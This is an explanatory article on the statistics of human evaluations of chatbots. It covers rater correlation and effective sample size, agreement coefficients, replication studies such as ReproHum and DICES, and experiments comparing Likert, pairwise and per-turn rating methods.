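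Suppose that each of ten raters gives a chatbot 20 ratings, making 200 in total. Two ratings by the same person have a correlation ρ of 0.3, because a lenient rater tends to give high scores throughout. If a single rating has variance σ², the average of *m* ratings by one person has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m}$$

With independent ratings, ρ is zero and the variance falls to σ²/*m*. With a ρ of 1, every rating by the same person is identical and extra ratings add nothing. Comparing the two formulas gives the effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative about the chatbot's average:

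$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{200}{1+19\times 0.3} \approx 30$$

This figure would rise only to about 33 if the ten raters gave a thousand ratings each, but it would be 200 if two hundred people gave one rating each.

In the A/B study, ten people rated each chatbot once, and a half-point gap gave a t of 1.12. If each person had instead held 20 conversations with their chatbot, and the averages and standard deviations had stayed the same, a t-test that counted all 400 ratings as independent would give a t of 5.0 and a p-value of about one in a million. The correct t is 1.93, with p about 0.07. The extra conversations make the result more precise, but much less than the t of 5.0 would suggest. If the chatbots were equal, counting all the ratings as independent would produce a false positive in about 45% of studies.

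The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings and run the t-test on the averages, ten for A and ten for B. If everyone rated both chatbots, the team should calculate one average difference per person and test those differences. Lin notes that when everyone contributes the same number of ratings, averaging is equivalent to fitting a multilevel (mixed-effects) model.

A mixed-effects model is more useful when people contribute different numbers of ratings, or when the conclusion should also cover new items. A random intercept gives each rater their own level of leniency, and a random slope also lets the difference between systems vary from rater to rater. Lin's example code has only intercepts, with a note that slopes may be needed. An analyst who leaves out the slopes in a crossed study assumes that raters don't differ in which system they prefer, which is the error behind the F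 of 18.62.

Neither remedy works for a very small panel. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent groups of observations as essentially descriptive, because every method for handling grouped observations becomes unreliable with so few groups. By that standard, the typical published evaluation, which has three raters, shows what those raters thought but gives little evidence about what other people would think.

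### Agreement and correlation

Many papers report inter-rater agreement instead of testing whether a result extends to other raters. For two raters who sort outputs into categories, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the proportion of outputs on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected if each assigned their own mix of categories at random. Plain kappa treats a 1 and a 2 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so weighted kappa is better suited to Likert ratings. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can also take account of distance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead estimates the share of variance in ratings that comes from the items rather than from the raters or noise.

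An ordinary correlation does not measure agreement. *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems* (2024) points out that two sets of scores can be perfectly correlated without sharing a single value.

The same paper therefore warns against using correlations to judge how well one evaluation method reproduces another. Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a second rater scores them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but the raters never give an answer the same score, and Krippendorff's alpha, with disagreements weighted by squared distance, is 0.

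Sadab and Sakhawat first reported correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 between their raters as "low but positive agreement". When they recalculated agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, it was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Part of the drop reflects differences in leniency between raters, which cancel out when the same raters score every system, so a low alpha alone doesn't invalidate such a comparison. But the raters also ranked the systems differently, with rank correlations of −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07 between pairs of raters, and this weakens the comparison more than the low alpha does.

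Agreement coefficients can also be low because the outputs hardly differ. Suppose two raters each score 100 answers, giving 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, but choose different answers for their 4s. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet kappa is −0.05, because two raters who give 5s and 4s at these rates would agree on 90.5% by chance. Reporting the raw percentage and the spread of scores alongside the coefficient lets readers recognize this case.

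The choice of systems matters for the same reason. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to rank AI-written reports answering scientific questions. Two experts independently judged each comparison, which involved three of six systems. They agreed 55.0% of the time across all pairs of systems, 55.3% for the two top-ranked systems, and 73.1% for the best and worst.

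How often two experts agree depends on the systems being compared as well as on the experts. Suppose each expert independently picks report A over report B with probability *p*, and ties are impossible. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If A is obviously better and *p* is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. If the reports are equally good, *p* is 0.5 and they agree half the time, however careful they are. A team can therefore raise its agreement figure by including one obviously bad system.

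The data only weakly support this explanation. There were 600 pairwise comparisons and 15 possible pairs of systems, so if the pairs appeared equally often, each figure for a single pair is based on about 40 comparisons. The 18-point difference would then have a standard error of about 11 points. Agreement also depends on how ties are scored. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when only one expert declared a tie. They report that giving such cases half credit would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But giving every disagreement half credit would raise it only to 77.5%, so the higher figure must come from some other rule.

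Average ratings can be reliable even when raters agree little about single outputs. For the film conversations described earlier, Müller and colleagues estimated that averaging about five ratings raised reliability from 0.30 to 0.69 for satisfaction and from 0.12 to 0.41 for humanness. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about ten raters per conversation for satisfaction and 30 for humanness.

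Raters can agree closely because they share a bias. If everyone on a panel prefers long answers, they will all overrate a wordy chatbot. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Training can make raters more consistent without removing a shared bias. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters independently scored five voice conversations on eight qualities. They then met a moderator to settle on a common reading of the scoring guide before rating the main set of 209 recordings. If raters agree after such a meeting, they apply the guide in the same way, but another panel might settle on a different reading.

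### When the panel is the population

Whether to treat raters as random or fixed depends on whom the conclusion is about. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats individual raters as random but the type of rater, human or AI, as fixed, because those are the two types it compares.

Treating raters as fixed is defensible when nobody else's opinion matters to the decision. If a clinic's three doctors are choosing a chatbot to draft their own letters, they are the whole population of interest. They can score a sample of drafts and use a test across drafts to predict which system they will prefer on average in future. They should still check each doctor's scores separately, because two of them may dislike the system that wins on average.

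A fixed panel can also be reasonable when raters apply a criterion that leaves little room for taste, such as whether a reply gives the correct opening hours. The team should check this by having several people score the same outputs from every system. If each person's scores show nearly the same differences between systems, the interaction between rater and system is small and the choice of raters matters less. Three raters give only a rough check, and expertise doesn't guarantee similar preferences. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's rankings most closely followed their own judgements of relevance and coverage, while another expert put much more weight on whether the citations supported the claims.

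Even the F of 18.62 supports a narrow conclusion. On new sentences of the same kind, these three Bangla speakers would probably give some of the eight systems higher average ratings than others. Ranking Gemma above Grok on a leaderboard is a broader claim, because it also covers people who were not on the panel.

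## Repeating an evaluation with other raters

Recruiting a second panel directly tests whether a ranking holds for other people, but few teams pay for the same evaluation twice. A cheaper method is to collect many ratings once, repeatedly draw small samples from them, treat each sample as a separate study, and count how often the studies produce the same ranking.

### Simulated repeats of a translation ranking

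A team at Google used this method in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Seven professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-to-German systems, and six did the same for 13 English-to-Chinese systems. Each set counted one human translation as a system. The translators labelled each error as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into a score. For each of 181 documents, the same three translators rated every system's output. This produced nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, which were usually one sentence long.

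To simulate a study, the researchers chose some of the documents and kept only some of the ratings, such as one translator's for each document. They ranked the systems by average score and tested every pair for a significant difference. After simulating many studies with the same design, they calculated its stable ranking probability:

$$\text{SRP}=\frac{\text{ordered pairs of studies in which the second keeps every significant difference in the first}}{\text{all ordered pairs of studies}}$$

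Suppose the first study finds A significantly better than B and C. The second study agrees if A also scores higher than both. The order of B and C doesn't matter, and the second study's differences don't have to be significant. If C scores even slightly higher than A, the pair of studies counts as a failure, even if A still beats B. The researchers wanted a strict measure because almost every simulated study could detect the largest differences between systems, and these differences dominated ordinary rank correlations.

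The measure is weak for small studies because it counts a study with no significant differences as stable, since a second study has nothing to contradict. In the A/B study, with a true gap of half a point and ten raters per chatbot, the stable ranking probability is about 97%, although only 18% of such studies detect the gap. This weakness matters less with 13 or 15 systems, some of which have very different ratings.

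The researchers improved the stability of the rankings most by having one translator rate all the systems' outputs for a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning outputs without restriction. A weaker scheme gave each translator equal numbers of outputs from every system, but from different documents. This cancels a translator's general leniency, but not their reaction to a particular document. It usually produced less stable rankings.

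The best way to divide the work was less clear. Equal shares made the German rankings more stable and the Chinese rankings less stable. Pairs of Chinese translators ranked the systems similarly over all the documents they shared (a rank correlation of 0.85), but much less so on single documents (0.29). For German, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.40. If translators agree overall but not on single documents, a ranking can be more stable when one person rates most of the documents than when several people each rate a few. The researchers still recommend equal shares, combined with training and clear guidelines to reduce disagreement on single documents.

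They also compared two ways of using the same number of ratings: rating a set of documents once, or rating half as many documents twice. One rating per document consistently gave the more stable ranking. A second rating of the same document helps average out the translators' quirks, but it gives no information about how the systems would handle another text. Rating a new document helps with both problems.

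These simulated repeats are more alike than two real studies would be, because they draw on the same six or seven translators. When two simulated studies with one rating per output include the same document, they use the same translator's rating about a third of the time. Like close agreement, a stable ranking can reflect a shared bias.

### Many raters for the same conversations

The Google team had only three ratings per output, so they couldn't test what happens with ten or a hundred. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides enough ratings of chatbot conversations to do so. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies in conversations of up to five turns. A diverse group of 123 raters in the United States then each judged the same 350 conversations. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions on 16 safety criteria, such as whether the conversation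 contained harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements per conversation. A second set contains 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in India and the United States who each judged only some of the conversations.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, used the DICES ratings, among others, to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings (*N* × *K*) between items (*N*) and ratings per item (*K*). It compared models meant to label items as people would, such as a program that flags unsafe conversations. The better model is the one whose labels are closer to people's.

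Their simulation first draws, for each item, the percentage of people who would choose each label, using a distribution fitted to real ratings. It then draws the human labels and model A's labels from these percentages. For model B, it mixes in a fixed proportion of random noise, so A is better by design. It computes a p-value by comparing the gap between A and B with the gaps that arise when the two models are equivalent. The table shows the smallest budget that produced a p-value of 0.05 or less with 30% noise, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

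| Ratings used | Matching the most common human label | Matching the full spread of labels |
|---|---|---|
| DICES conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Social media comments rated for toxicity | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Texts rated for offensiveness in 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

If an evaluation uses only each item's most common label, collecting more ratings per item means rating fewer items. It can also help the worse model, because random errors rarely change the most common label when an item has many ratings. If the evaluation measures the spread of opinion, a model has to match the percentage of people who object to a conversation, and one or two ratings are too few to estimate that percentage.

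Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluations often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a team divides them well. The table supports the conclusion about raters per item mainly for the spread of opinion. The conclusion about total ratings needs care, because 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. Six can be enough in the simulation because it adds the same proportion of noise to B's labels on every item. A real model might do well on politics and badly on medical advice, and six conversations could easily miss the difference.

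The best number of ratings also depended on the statistic. For the spread of opinion in the DICES data, 80 ratings per conversation gave the lowest p-value, but seven gave the narrowest confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on new ratings because, they say, collecting them would exceed their lab's budget.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached similar conclusions with simulated numerical ratings. For many measures, even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few. One measure was the distance between a model's average answer to each item and people's average. With 1,000 items, a comparison on this measure needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance.

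When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which A came closer to people than B did, adding items worked better than adding ratings per item. Suppose A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12. If more ratings change A's error to 0.11, the average error changes, but A's error is still smaller than B's, so the count stays the same. Extra ratings of that item therefore add little, while another item adds a new comparison to the count.

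The 25,000 ratings in this example and the 1,000 in Korn and Welty's summary don't contradict each other, because the simulations used different measures and different gaps between the models. A team can't take either number as a general requirement.

### Keeping track of each rater

Both simulations treat the ratings of different items as independent, although in DICES the same 123 people rated every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) measures the effect of this assumption by resampling the real ratings, either drawing one group of raters for all conversations or drawing new raters for each conversation. With the second method, differences between strict and lenient raters largely average out across conversations, so results look more certain than they are.

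With 5,000 ratings and 30% noise, the p-value for matching the most common label was 0.045 when the simulation kept the same raters, but 0.019 when it drew new ones for each conversation. With 20% noise, drawing new raters gave a significant result with 25,000 ratings, whereas keeping the same raters gave none with any number of ratings up to 50,000.

The toxicity ratings are structured differently, with each group of raters judging a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept these batches together, the budget needed for significance at 30% noise became two to five times as large, depending on the measure.

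When the researchers also cut DICES down to five raters and repeated the analysis, the p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity data, which has five ratings per comment. Resampling five people's ratings, even thousands of times, doesn't add anyone else's opinion. A team that wants to know how much raters differ has to collect ratings from a larger group at least once.

### More raters or more items

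The Google team prefers one rating per item, while the other group often recommends more than ten. Part of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the number of ratings per item from the total number of raters.

Suppose a team can afford 600 ratings of each of two chatbots, and anyone who rates an item scores both chatbots' answers to it. With *R* raters and *N* items in total, the variance of the average gap has the same three parts as in the earlier calculation for three raters and 100 items:

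$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{600}$$

The noise term depends only on the budget, so the design affects only the other two terms, which reflect raters' leanings towards one chatbot and differences between items.

The table gives the standard error of the gap in points on the rating scale, with a noise of one point. In the first setting, σ_rater and σ_item are both 0.4. This σ_rater is close to the values for the emoji ratings and for the high-variance simulations by Card and colleagues. In the second setting, raters have similar preferences (σ_rater = 0.1), but the gap varies a lot between items (σ_item = 0.8).

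| Design | Ratings per item | Standard error, raters differ | Standard error, items differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters score the same 200 items | 3 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 raters score the same 60 items | 10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 30 raters score the same 20 items | 30 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 30 raters score 20 different items each | 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

When everyone scores the same items, thirty raters give the most precise result if raters differ, and three do if items differ. The last design is more precise than the others in both settings. It uses the same thirty people as the third design and gives each the same amount of work, but spreads their ratings over 600 items instead of 20.

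To estimate an average gap, a team should have many raters in total but doesn't need many ratings of each item. This fits the Google team's result, because their studies with one rating per document still used the whole pool of translators. That result therefore doesn't support hiring a single rater. Live conversations already provide one rating per item from many raters if each person has their own conversation and rates it first-hand.

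Training reduces the σ_rater used in the calculation. The translators were professionals who regularly used the same detailed error scheme, and the Google team warns that its advice may not apply to untrained raters. If a small expert panel shares the same standards, it can use its time to rate more items. Training may be undesirable when raters judge whether a chatbot is pleasant, because the researchers want to know how ordinary users differ.

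One rating per item is a poor design for measuring that spread. Suppose 10% of all ratings in a safety study are "unsafe". Everyone might find the same one in ten conversations unsafe, or one person in ten might object to every conversation. With a single rating per conversation, these situations look the same, although a developer would respond to them differently. Three ratings per conversation help only a little. If 20% of people consider a conversation unsafe, there is a 51% chance that none of three random raters will object, compared with 11% for ten raters.

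### Why few published evaluations can be repeated

ReproHum, a project involving more than twenty universities and companies, set out to rerun published human evaluations with new raters. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for suitable evaluations.

The researchers searched for papers from 2018 to 2022 in two leading venues for language processing and found 177. They excluded 61, for example because a repeat would need doctors as raters or require paying raters more than $2,000 in total. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers had all the information needed to repeat the study publicly available, so the researchers wrote to every paper's authors. They got replies about 45 papers and enough information to continue with 20. Many of the other authors who replied couldn't send the outputs or the rating form,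 most often because a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Some companies declined for business reasons.

After further questions, Belz and colleagues had complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. The problems they list include:

- errors in the published scores that made systems look better or worse than they were
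- items that raters saw in a fixed order because the randomization had failed
- attention checks for only some of the raters, with the researchers keeping work that raters had finished before failing
- a preferred rater's judgement in place of an average.

The researchers then dropped their plan to copy the original studies exactly and decided to correct and standardize each experiment, have two laboratories run the new version, and compare the two laboratories' results. This can show whether a well-documented evaluation gives consistent results with different raters. It is less informative about the original conclusion, because a difference from the first study might come from the corrections.

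The 13% is the share of studies the team could repeat, not the share with correct results. It also depends on which authors answered the team's emails, and those with careful records may have been more willing to reply. If so, the flaws in five of the six experiments would be particularly worrying, but six experiments are too few to estimate reliably how common such flaws are.

### A dialogue evaluation with new raters

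Other researchers have repeated individual evaluations for a series of shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same problem. The series ran as ReproGen in 2021 and 2022 and continued as ReproNLP, which held its third round in 2025. For the 2022 round, Braggaar, Tomas and colleagues (*A reproduction study of methods for evaluating dialogue system output*, 2022) repeated a 2019 chatbot experiment by Santhanam and Shaikh.

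The original experiment compared four rating methods, each with 40 raters and 50 conversations. For every conversation, raters judged the readability and coherence of four replies, three from chatbots and one from a person. One group used a six-point Likert scale, two used magnitude estimation (scoring each reply relative to a reference value), and the last ranked the replies from best to worst. Braggaar and colleagues recruited new groups of 40 to 42 people and followed the original surveys as closely as they could.

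They counted five of the eight original findings as replicated. The finding that Likert ratings had the lowest agreement of the four methods, the most important one for anyone choosing a rating method, was not among them. In 2019, the intraclass correlations for Likert ratings were 0.59 for readability and 0.77 for coherence. In the repeat, they were 0.87 and 0.93, level with the best method for readability and higher than the other methods for coherence. For magnitude estimation with a constant reference value, the correlation for readability fell from 0.95 to 0.81.

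The second panel reversed the conclusion about which method was more reliable, but its scores for individual replies were fairly similar to the first panel's. Average Likert scores from the two studies had a correlation of 0.64 for readability and 0.82 for coherence.

Three of the five replicated findings concern who the raters were. People were more consistent if they worked faster than average, had never evaluated a chatbot's output, or had never used a conversational agent. But in the repeat, the more consistent group was always the larger one. The high values in both studies suggest that the researchers reported intraclass correlations for a group's average, which rise with the number of raters. In the ranking condition, the five people with experience of evaluating chatbots had a coefficient of 0.28 for readability, compared with 0.81 for the other 35. If those 35 had individually been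 no more consistent than the five, their coefficient would still have been about 0.73. The differences that replicated may therefore be a side effect of group size.

Differences between the two studies may also have affected the result. The new raters spent an average of 58 minutes on the Likert survey, compared with 33 in the original study. Braggaar and colleagues had to retype all four surveys, which took about four hours each. They couldn't reconstruct how the original researchers had transformed the magnitude-estimation scores, so some of the changes in the results for those methods may come from the analysis instead of the raters.

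### What counts as a successful repetition

Summarizing the result as five out of eight is convenient but gives a central conclusion the same weight as a minor one. ReproHum instead uses different measures for different types of result. For a single score, such as a chatbot's average rating, it uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated scores divided by their mean. For a set of scores, it uses the correlation between the two studies, and for labels it uses an agreement coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers also list each stated conclusion and record whether the repeat confirms it.

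These measures can disagree. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated an evaluation in which people rated the fluency of scientific definitions written by three models. The new raters gave lower scores, but the models' relative results were comparable. The repeat therefore succeeded for the purpose of choosing between the models, but not for deciding whether a model reaches a fixed standard of fluency.

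The coefficient of variation also depends on how the researcher numbers the scale. If chatbot A averages 4.0 in one study and 3.6 in the next on a scale from 1 to 5, the coefficient is about 7%, before a correction for small samples. If the same five answers are numbered from 0 to 4, the averages become 3.0 and 2.6, and the coefficient rises to about 10%.

Requiring a significant result in both studies is too strict a test of whether a comparison of two chatbots replicates. With the A/B study's ten raters per chatbot and a true gap of half a point, only about 3% of pairs of studies would pass. Even if each study had 80% power, both would be significant only 64% of the time. Requiring only that the same chatbot score higher in both studies is too lenient. Two A/B studies would agree on the leader about 77% of the time with this true gap, but they would also agree half the time if the chatbots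 were equal.

The team can learn more by comparing the sizes of the two gaps, with their uncertainty. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is √2 × 0.447, or 0.63 points, so they can differ by almost 1.3 points without being significantly inconsistent. The results are still compatible if A leads by half a point in the first study and B leads by half a point in the second. A repeat this small can hardly refute the original, but if the two studies used the same design and similar raters, the team can combine them into a more precise estimate.

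## Experiments comparing ways of rating the same chatbots

Some experiments compare different methods of rating the same chatbots, rather than repeating one method with new raters. They show how much a result depends on how researchers ask the question. Most of them used chatbots from before ChatGPT, so their conclusions about particular systems are out of date, but some of their findings about how people judge chatbots should still apply.

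### Five methods and four related chatbots

Smith and colleagues compared four closely related chatbots. The main one, BlenderBot3B, had 2.7 billion parameters, had been fine-tuned on dialogue and had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Each of the others differed from it mainly in one way: one had no minimum reply length, one had 90 million parameters, and one had not been fine-tuned on dialogue.

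People judged these chatbots in five ways. In three of them, raters chose between two replies at every turn of a live chat, between two finished conversations that people had with chatbots, or between two "self-chats", in which each chatbot had talked to itself. For the other two, raters talked to a single chatbot, marked each of its replies as good or not, and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end. All five methods covered which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation, how human each one sounded and how interesting it was.

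To put the methods on one scale, Smith and colleagues calculated how often BlenderBot3B beat each of the other chatbots. For the single-chatbot methods, they repeatedly drew ratings of BlenderBot3B and another chatbot and counted how often BlenderBot3B's were higher. The table gives the range of win rates across the three questions.

| Method | Against the version with no minimum length | Against the smaller version | Against the version without fine-tuning |
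|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at each turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Choose between conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Choose between self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Mark each reply of one chatbot | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Rate one chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

No method gave the highest win rates in all three comparisons. Side-by-side methods gave much higher win rates than the others when the chatbots differed in reply length, which is easy to see when two texts are next to each other. Choosing at each turn worked best when one of the chatbots had not been fine-tuned and its replies often made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice such replies more readily during their own conversation than when reading someone else's. The 1-to-5 rating was slightly better than the other methods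 at distinguishing the large and small versions.

A higher win rate isn't always stronger evidence. For the turn-by-turn methods, the table counts whole conversations. On the preference question, BlenderBot3B won 82% of single turns against the version without fine-tuning, but it won the majority of turns in 93% of conversations. Taking the majority mostly explains the increase, since a coin that lands heads 82% of the time would win a best-of-five about 96% of the time. Counting by conversation also leaves fewer results to analyse, because five choices become one.

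The comparison also assumes that BlenderBot3B is the better chatbot. That is plausible when its rival writes nonsense, but less clear when the two differ only in length. If seeing replies side by side makes people favour the longer text regardless of its content, the comparison counts that bias in the method's favour. Raters' written reasons suggest that some of the preference was genuine. People who chose the longer replies often used words such as "information" and "detailed", while those who chose the shorter ones used "simple" and "direct".

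### One comparison worked through

On the preference question, BlenderBot3B averaged 4.19 on the 1-to-5 scale and the smaller version averaged 3.97. Each chatbot had about 68 conversations, and the standard deviation was around 1. This gives

$$t = \frac{4.19-3.97}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{68}+\frac{1}{68}}} \approx 1.3$$

and a p-value of about 0.2. If the true gap is 0.22 points, the sample-size formula gives about 320 conversations per chatbot for 80% power. This treats all the ratings as independent, although the same person could rate several of the chatbots.

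The same people also answered questions about humanness and interest for the same conversations. The larger version led by 0.55 points on humanness (t is about 3.2) and by 0.39 on interest (t is about 2.3). A team that asked only about preference would have reported no significant difference, despite the clear one on humanness.

Smith and colleagues also checked how much each method's win rates varied over time by dividing the ratings into batches that each represented 45 minutes of work. The standard deviation of win rates between batches was 14 to 16 percentage points for the final 1-to-5 ratings, 6 to 9 points for choices between self-chats, and 8 to 11 points for single choices between replies. When the researchers counted only the winner of each conversation, turn-by-turn methods lost their advantage of lower variation, and in two of the three comparisons they varied more than the final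 ratings.

Much of this variation comes from the number of ratings that fit into a batch. A rater who compares finished conversations can make about 40 choices in 45 minutes, and with that many choices, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. A rater who must hold a conversation before giving each score produces far fewer ratings in that time. The single-chatbot scores also depend on the day they were collected, and collecting a larger batch on the same day doesn't remove that effect.

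Later replies predicted the final rating better than earlier ones, which suggests that people remember the end of a chat best. The first reply could also be misleading. BlenderBot3B won only 26% to 31% of first turns against the smaller version, possibly because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

### Letting raters accept several replies

Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, object that Smith and colleagues had to assume which chatbot was better before they could say which method worked best. In their own study at Amazon, Liu and colleagues made no such assumption and looked for methods that detected differences with few ratings and agreed with one another about the ranking.

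The experiments used four chatbots built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Three were large and each fine-tuned on different data, and the fourth was smaller. At each turn, raters saw replies from one, two or all four chatbots. In one setting they had to choose the best reply, and in another they could select every acceptable reply, or none. If they selected none, the conversation continued with either a random reply or a better one written by the rater.

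Before most of the experiments, the researchers calculated how many turns each setting needed for 80% power to detect a difference in win rate of 10 percentage points, which they took as the smallest difference that mattered.

| Setting | Turns needed |
|---|---|
| Two chatbots, choose one reply | 196 |
| Two chatbots, select all acceptable replies | 667 |
| Four chatbots, choose one reply | 430 |
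| Four chatbots, select all acceptable replies | 445 |
| One chatbot, accept or reject the reply | 126 |

The turn counts for forced choice and free selection aren't directly comparable because they refer to different gaps between the chatbots. With forced choice, 196 turns are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from an even split. The other chatbot then wins 40%, so the gap is 20 points. With free selection, 667 turns are enough to detect a gap of 10 points. To detect a 10-point gap with forced choice (55% against 45%), a team would need about 785 turns.

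Forced choice and free selection put the chatbots in much the same order. In forced choices, raters preferred the large baseline chatbot to each of its three rivals 61% or 62% of the time. With free selection, its lead over two of them was still significant, at 10 to 12 points, but its lead over the third fell from 24 points to 6, which was not significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that forced choice can exaggerate a difference when both replies are equally good or bad. Unlike forced choice, free selection also shows how often both chatbots fail.

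Their calculation treats every turn as independent, although about 200 turns came from only 20 conversations. They checked whether a chatbot that won one turn had an advantage on the next and found no consistent effect, but this doesn't rule out that some raters prefer one chatbot throughout. If turns in the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.1, the 199 turns in one comparison would provide as much information as about 105 independent turns.

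When raters saw one reply at a time, they accepted 94% of replies from the smallest chatbot and 83% to 87% from the larger ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the smallest chatbot's lead to raters who accepted everything, but they couldn't distinguish these raters from people who liked every reply. With only 11 to 13 conversations per chatbot, a few such raters could have changed the ranking.

Side-by-side choices were also biased towards the reply shown first, which raters selected 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the other. Random ordering stops this from favouring either chatbot on average. A team that always showed its new system first would give it an advantage of about 6 percentage points.

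### Single scores and side-by-side choices on the same texts

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, found much less support for side-by-side comparison. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, and other people then judged the transcripts. The researchers compared each of the six pairs of chatbots on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency, so each method had 48 chances to detect a significant difference.

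Rating whole conversations from 1 to 5, with 32 conversations per chatbot, revealed 18 significant differences. Choosing the better of two conversations side by side, with 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of chatbots, revealed 6. Chance alone would produce two or three. A likely reason for the gap is that a choice records only which conversation is better, whereas two ratings also show by how much. Choosing also took longer, at 4.4 minutes per conversation compared with 2.8 for rating.

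Rating every reply from 1 to 5 revealed 26 differences but took about 20 minutes per conversation. Finch and colleagues prefer a method in which raters answer yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier. Raters mostly agreed more on these labels than on 1-to-5 scores, and the labels better predicted how the students had rated their own conversations. The labels revealed 53 differences in 96 comparisons, but the test treated replies from the same conversation as independent, which makes it too easy to get significant results. For overall quality, the researchers still think a 1-to-5 rating of the whole conversation may be the most cost-effective and robust method.

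The two methods can also disagree about a single pair of texts. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and separately asked people to choose between pairs of the same responses. A higher score for one response in a pair counted as a preference for it. The scores and the choices agreed in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons.

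Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of the comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. Part of the disagreement is also ordinary variation between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one person's side-by-side choices matched the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side declared a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, scores and choices agree about 63% of the time. So changing the method may have added little disagreement beyond what different people produce with the same method.

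The rating method did affect a comparison between two improved versions of Alpaca. The researchers trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 candidate responses. When people judged the results side by side, the version based on choices gained 11.2 percentage points over the original and the version based on scores gained 5.3. A team that reported only this result would have announced a clear winner. When people scored responses individually, the version based on choices gained 4.3 points and the version based on scores gained 5. The change in order could be partly chance, because with 553 test instructions the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points.

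Experiments with AI judges, which can score the same texts many times, show why the methods might differ. A side-by-side view makes small differences easier to detect, including differences that shouldn't matter. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one judge of recorded speech gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence. When it had to choose between the two versions, it picked the one with the silence only about 7% of the time, a strong preference that its whole-number scale had hidden. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that direct comparison made AI judges more likely to favour assertive, wordy or flattering responses, even though they were told to assess only whether a response followed its instructions. People may behave differently, but the length comparison by Smith and colleagues fits the same pattern.

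### Scales, rankings and anchors

*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared different ways for raters to answer, using Likert ratings, ranking and two versions of magnitude estimation. Braggaar and colleagues later repeated the experiment. In magnitude estimation, raters saw a reference reply with a number attached, which was always 100 in one version and calculated by a program in the other.

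Likert ratings had the lowest agreement in the original study, but the coefficients counted consistent differences in strictness between raters as disagreement. When Santhanam and Shaikh used a version that ignores such differences, the Likert figures rose from 0.59 to 0.75 for readability and from 0.77 to 0.83 for coherence, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for ranking. Much of the Likert scale's apparent weakness therefore came from differences in raters' leniency, which cancel out in a crossed design.

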